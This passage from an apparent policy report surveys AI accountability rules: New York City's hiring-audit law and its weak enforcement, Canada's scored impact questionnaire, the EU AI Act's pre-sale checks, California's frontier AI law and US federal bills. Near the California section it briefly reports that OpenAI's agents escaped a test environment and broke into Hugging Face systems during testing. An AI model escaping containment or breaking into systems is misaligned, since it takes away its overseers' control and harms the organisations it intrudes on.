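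The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency in charge of enforcement, mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

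The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data, and how the companies published the results. One company may account for several of these issues, and nobody has established that each issue broke the law. Even so, the difference suggests that the city's review was superficial. The department had not consulted the city's technology office or followed its formal procedure for such reviews.

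All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The city's review therefore missed employers that use a tool and publish nothing, which are the most likely to be breaking the law. The state's auditors looked further, searching recent federal discrimination cases and Federal Trade Commission complaints for sellers and users of hiring tools that the law might cover.

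The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It would not investigate why so few people complained, set up a process to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants usually cannot tell whether a tool affected the decision or how much.

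Enforcement may now be getting stricter. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff.

Counting audits misses some of the law's effects. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using automated tools. That protects applicants from a biased tool, but the people who replace it may also be biased, and nobody has to audit their decisions. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to think about using AI responsibly and to write down how their systems worked.

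### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to assess any automated system before using it to make or support decisions about people (Government of Canada, 2025). A department cannot avoid the assessment by giving the system's output slightly less weight, whereas a New York employer can avoid a bias audit that way.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that a department would fill out if, for example, it wanted software to sort applications for a benefit. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce that risk.

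Its staff first answer the risk questions, which cover the project's purpose, the people it affects, the data and the algorithm. These include whether applicants are especially vulnerable, how serious a wrong decision would be and whether the department could reverse it. Each answer adds points, and riskier answers add more. The raw score is the total as a percentage of the maximum.

The staff then answer the questions about reducing risk, such as whom they have consulted, whether they have a process for testing the data for bias and whether an applicant can challenge a decision. If they get at least 80% of the available points on these questions, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The final score puts the project at one of four levels. The table shows some of the duties at each level as of 2024.

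| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26% to 50% | At least one expert | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51% to 75% | At least one expert | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | Above 75% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

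If the benefit software has a raw score of 52%, it belongs at level III, where a person must make each final decision. Good answers about reducing risk lower the score to 0.85 × 52%, or about 44%. That puts the software at level II, where it may decide by itself. A department that wants full automation therefore has a reason to answer those questions generously.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to publish the results before the system goes into use and to update them if the system's function or scope changes.

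Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. According to the same article, the scholar Fenwick McKelvey thought that a questionnaire might be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score left room for interpretation.

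The government has reviewed the rules several times. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists problems with expert review, the scope of the rules and the timing of publication, among other things. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that officials have changed the assessment's questions and scoring over time and describe it as a work in progress. Revising a new procedure in this way is sensible, but changes in scoring make it harder to compare older assessments with newer ones.

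### The case for impact assessments and against them

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by the US law professor Andrew Selbst, sets out supporters' two main arguments for these assessments. The first is that an assessment makes people think about possible harm while the system is still easy to change. The second is that it leaves a record of what they expected and why they made their choices, which courts, regulators and researchers can later compare with what happened. Such a record would help distinguish a harm that nobody considered from one the maker knew about.

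Critics object that the people who want to use a system are scoring it themselves. New York City's government has the same problem, because it relies on its agencies to report which AI systems they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Selbst accepts that companies will have a lot of discretion, since outsiders rarely know enough about a system to assess it without the maker's help. He expects many companies to treat the assessment as routine compliance. He still thinks assessments can be worthwhile, because lawmakers would learn from even imperfect records how companies build these systems and what rules might work. Publication and outside review can also discourage the most generous answers, but only if somebody reads the assessments.

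Another criticism concerns who decides what counts as harm. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that assessments measure "impacts", which are stand-ins for the harm people experience. Experts tend to choose impacts they know how to measure. For example, a benefits department might record how often its software makes a mistake, but not how many people miss their rent while they appeal. Metcalf and colleagues favour involving the people affected in deciding what to assess. This takes time, and the few people who come to a meeting may not represent everyone else. But it costs little compared with most software projects, and people who have claimed a benefit are likely to know about problems that the software's developers have never encountered.

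The AI Now Institute, a US research group, helped to popularise these assessments. In a 2018 report on public agencies, it proposed letting the public comment on assessments and letting outside researchers examine systems over time. In 2023, however, it warned in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* that a policy centred on audits could strengthen large technology companies and distract from firmer measures, such as limits on how they may use AI. New York's experience partly supports this, since employers there can comply with the law without fixing anything. But a government needs evidence of harm if it wants to ban a product, and audits can supply some of that evidence.

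Staff may also fill in the forms after managers have decided to go ahead. Requiring an assessment before a system goes into use does not prevent this, because by then the department may have signed a contract and spent most of the budget. An assessment would have more influence if the department had to complete a first version before receiving funding and a final version before launch.

### The EU's checks before sale

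The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring a check before high-risk AI systems can be sold. These include systems used for purposes such as hiring, education, credit or policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the maker must manage risks, examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The maker must then carry out a "conformity assessment", a check that the system meets these requirements.

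The makers of most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, do the check themselves and sign a declaration. An outside organisation approved by a national government checks systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, unless the maker has fully applied official EU standards and chooses to do the check itself. For AI in a medical device or similar product, the check is part of the existing approval process, which often involves an outside organisation.

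A hiring tool can therefore go on sale in the EU after what amounts to an internal audit. This is weaker than a third-party audit, but in some ways stronger than New York's law. The EU rules place the duty on the maker, who has the data and can change the product, and they ban the sale of a system that fails to meet the requirements. National regulators can ask for the maker's documents and impose fines, so a false declaration carries some risk, which will depend on how often regulators check.

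These requirements are not yet in force. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, now have until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

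The same regulation may make bias easier to measure. European privacy law restricts the use of data about race, which makes it hard for companies to calculate error rates for each racial group. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the regulation's changes give companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

### California's law on the most advanced AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a policy on how they assess and reduce severe risks. The law is about catastrophes, so it would not normally cover a model that ranks Black applicants unfairly.

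In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this law at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that OpenAI had published a policy in May that committed the company to assessing each new model and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. But the system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers.

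OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer policy explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project responds that the older framework does not assess loss of control. If true, this is a serious gap, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

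OpenAI's defence is stronger for cyberattacks, which it tested at length under the older framework, than for an area that the framework does not cover. It could also have assigned tiers without publishing them, and the outcome might then depend on exactly what its policy promised. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had also rejected an earlier accusation by the Midas Project about a different model. An accusation by a campaign group does not establish a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

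Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that companies choose their own rules under this law and only have to follow those. A company that makes specific promises is therefore easier to catch breaking them than one that makes vague promises. Lawmakers could avoid rewarding vagueness by setting a minimum for what each policy must contain.

California's AI law also has gaps in what companies must report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the law did not require a report of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law's protections during a model's development, before its release.

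### Federal bills

No US federal law requires a general check of an AI model before its release. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits and publish reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

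Capitol Releases quotes a supporter of the bill, Andrew Freedman of the AI policy group Fathom, who argues that technology changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for what happens in the real world. That accountability is essential because verifiers who compete for AI companies' business would be tempted to be lenient, like New York's garages, unless a regulator assigned them or checked their work.

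By December there were three major AI proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison in the AI policy publication Transformer.

| Proposal | Main check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
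| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties without their developers intending it | Discussion draft |

Schiff's bill would change what happens when there isn't enough evidence about a model. Companies can now release a model unless someone shows a good reason to stop it. If companies needed approval first, they would have to satisfy the regulator, and a missing test would delay the release. Useful models would also arrive later, and a regulator that gets blamed for disasters but not for delays may be too cautious. The regulator would need staff who can judge the tests.

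Evaluators inside a company could see problems that an audit at the end would miss, such as a break-in during testing. They would not depend on the company for their pay, but they might come to sympathise with its staff or hope for a job there. Most parts of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. None of the three proposals is mainly about racial bias, so passing them would do little to help job applicants or people wrongly matched by the police.

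### Whether any of these laws has reduced bias

No study has yet measured whether a law requiring audits or impact assessments made AI less biased. Studies of Local Law 144, which count what employers published and assess its quality, show that few audits are public, many lack important data and enforcement was weak. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from the published audits whether the law reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

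A rise in the average impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.90 could mean that the tools had become fairer, or that employers with bad results had stopped publishing them. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of those successors seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report, so comparing the two could not show a change over time.

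Researchers could better measure a law's effect by sending employers matched applications that differ only in signs of race, before and after the law takes effect, both in the city concerned and in similar cities without such a law. Suppose employers in the city called back 12% of white applicants and 8% of Black applicants before the law, and 12% and 10% afterwards. The gap would have fallen from four percentage points to two. If it fell from four points to three in the other cities over the same period, the law would account for about one point of the drop. Detecting a change that small would take many thousands of applications. It is too late to collect data from before July 2023 in New York, but the EU's new deadline leaves about a year to collect baseline data on hiring tools in Europe.
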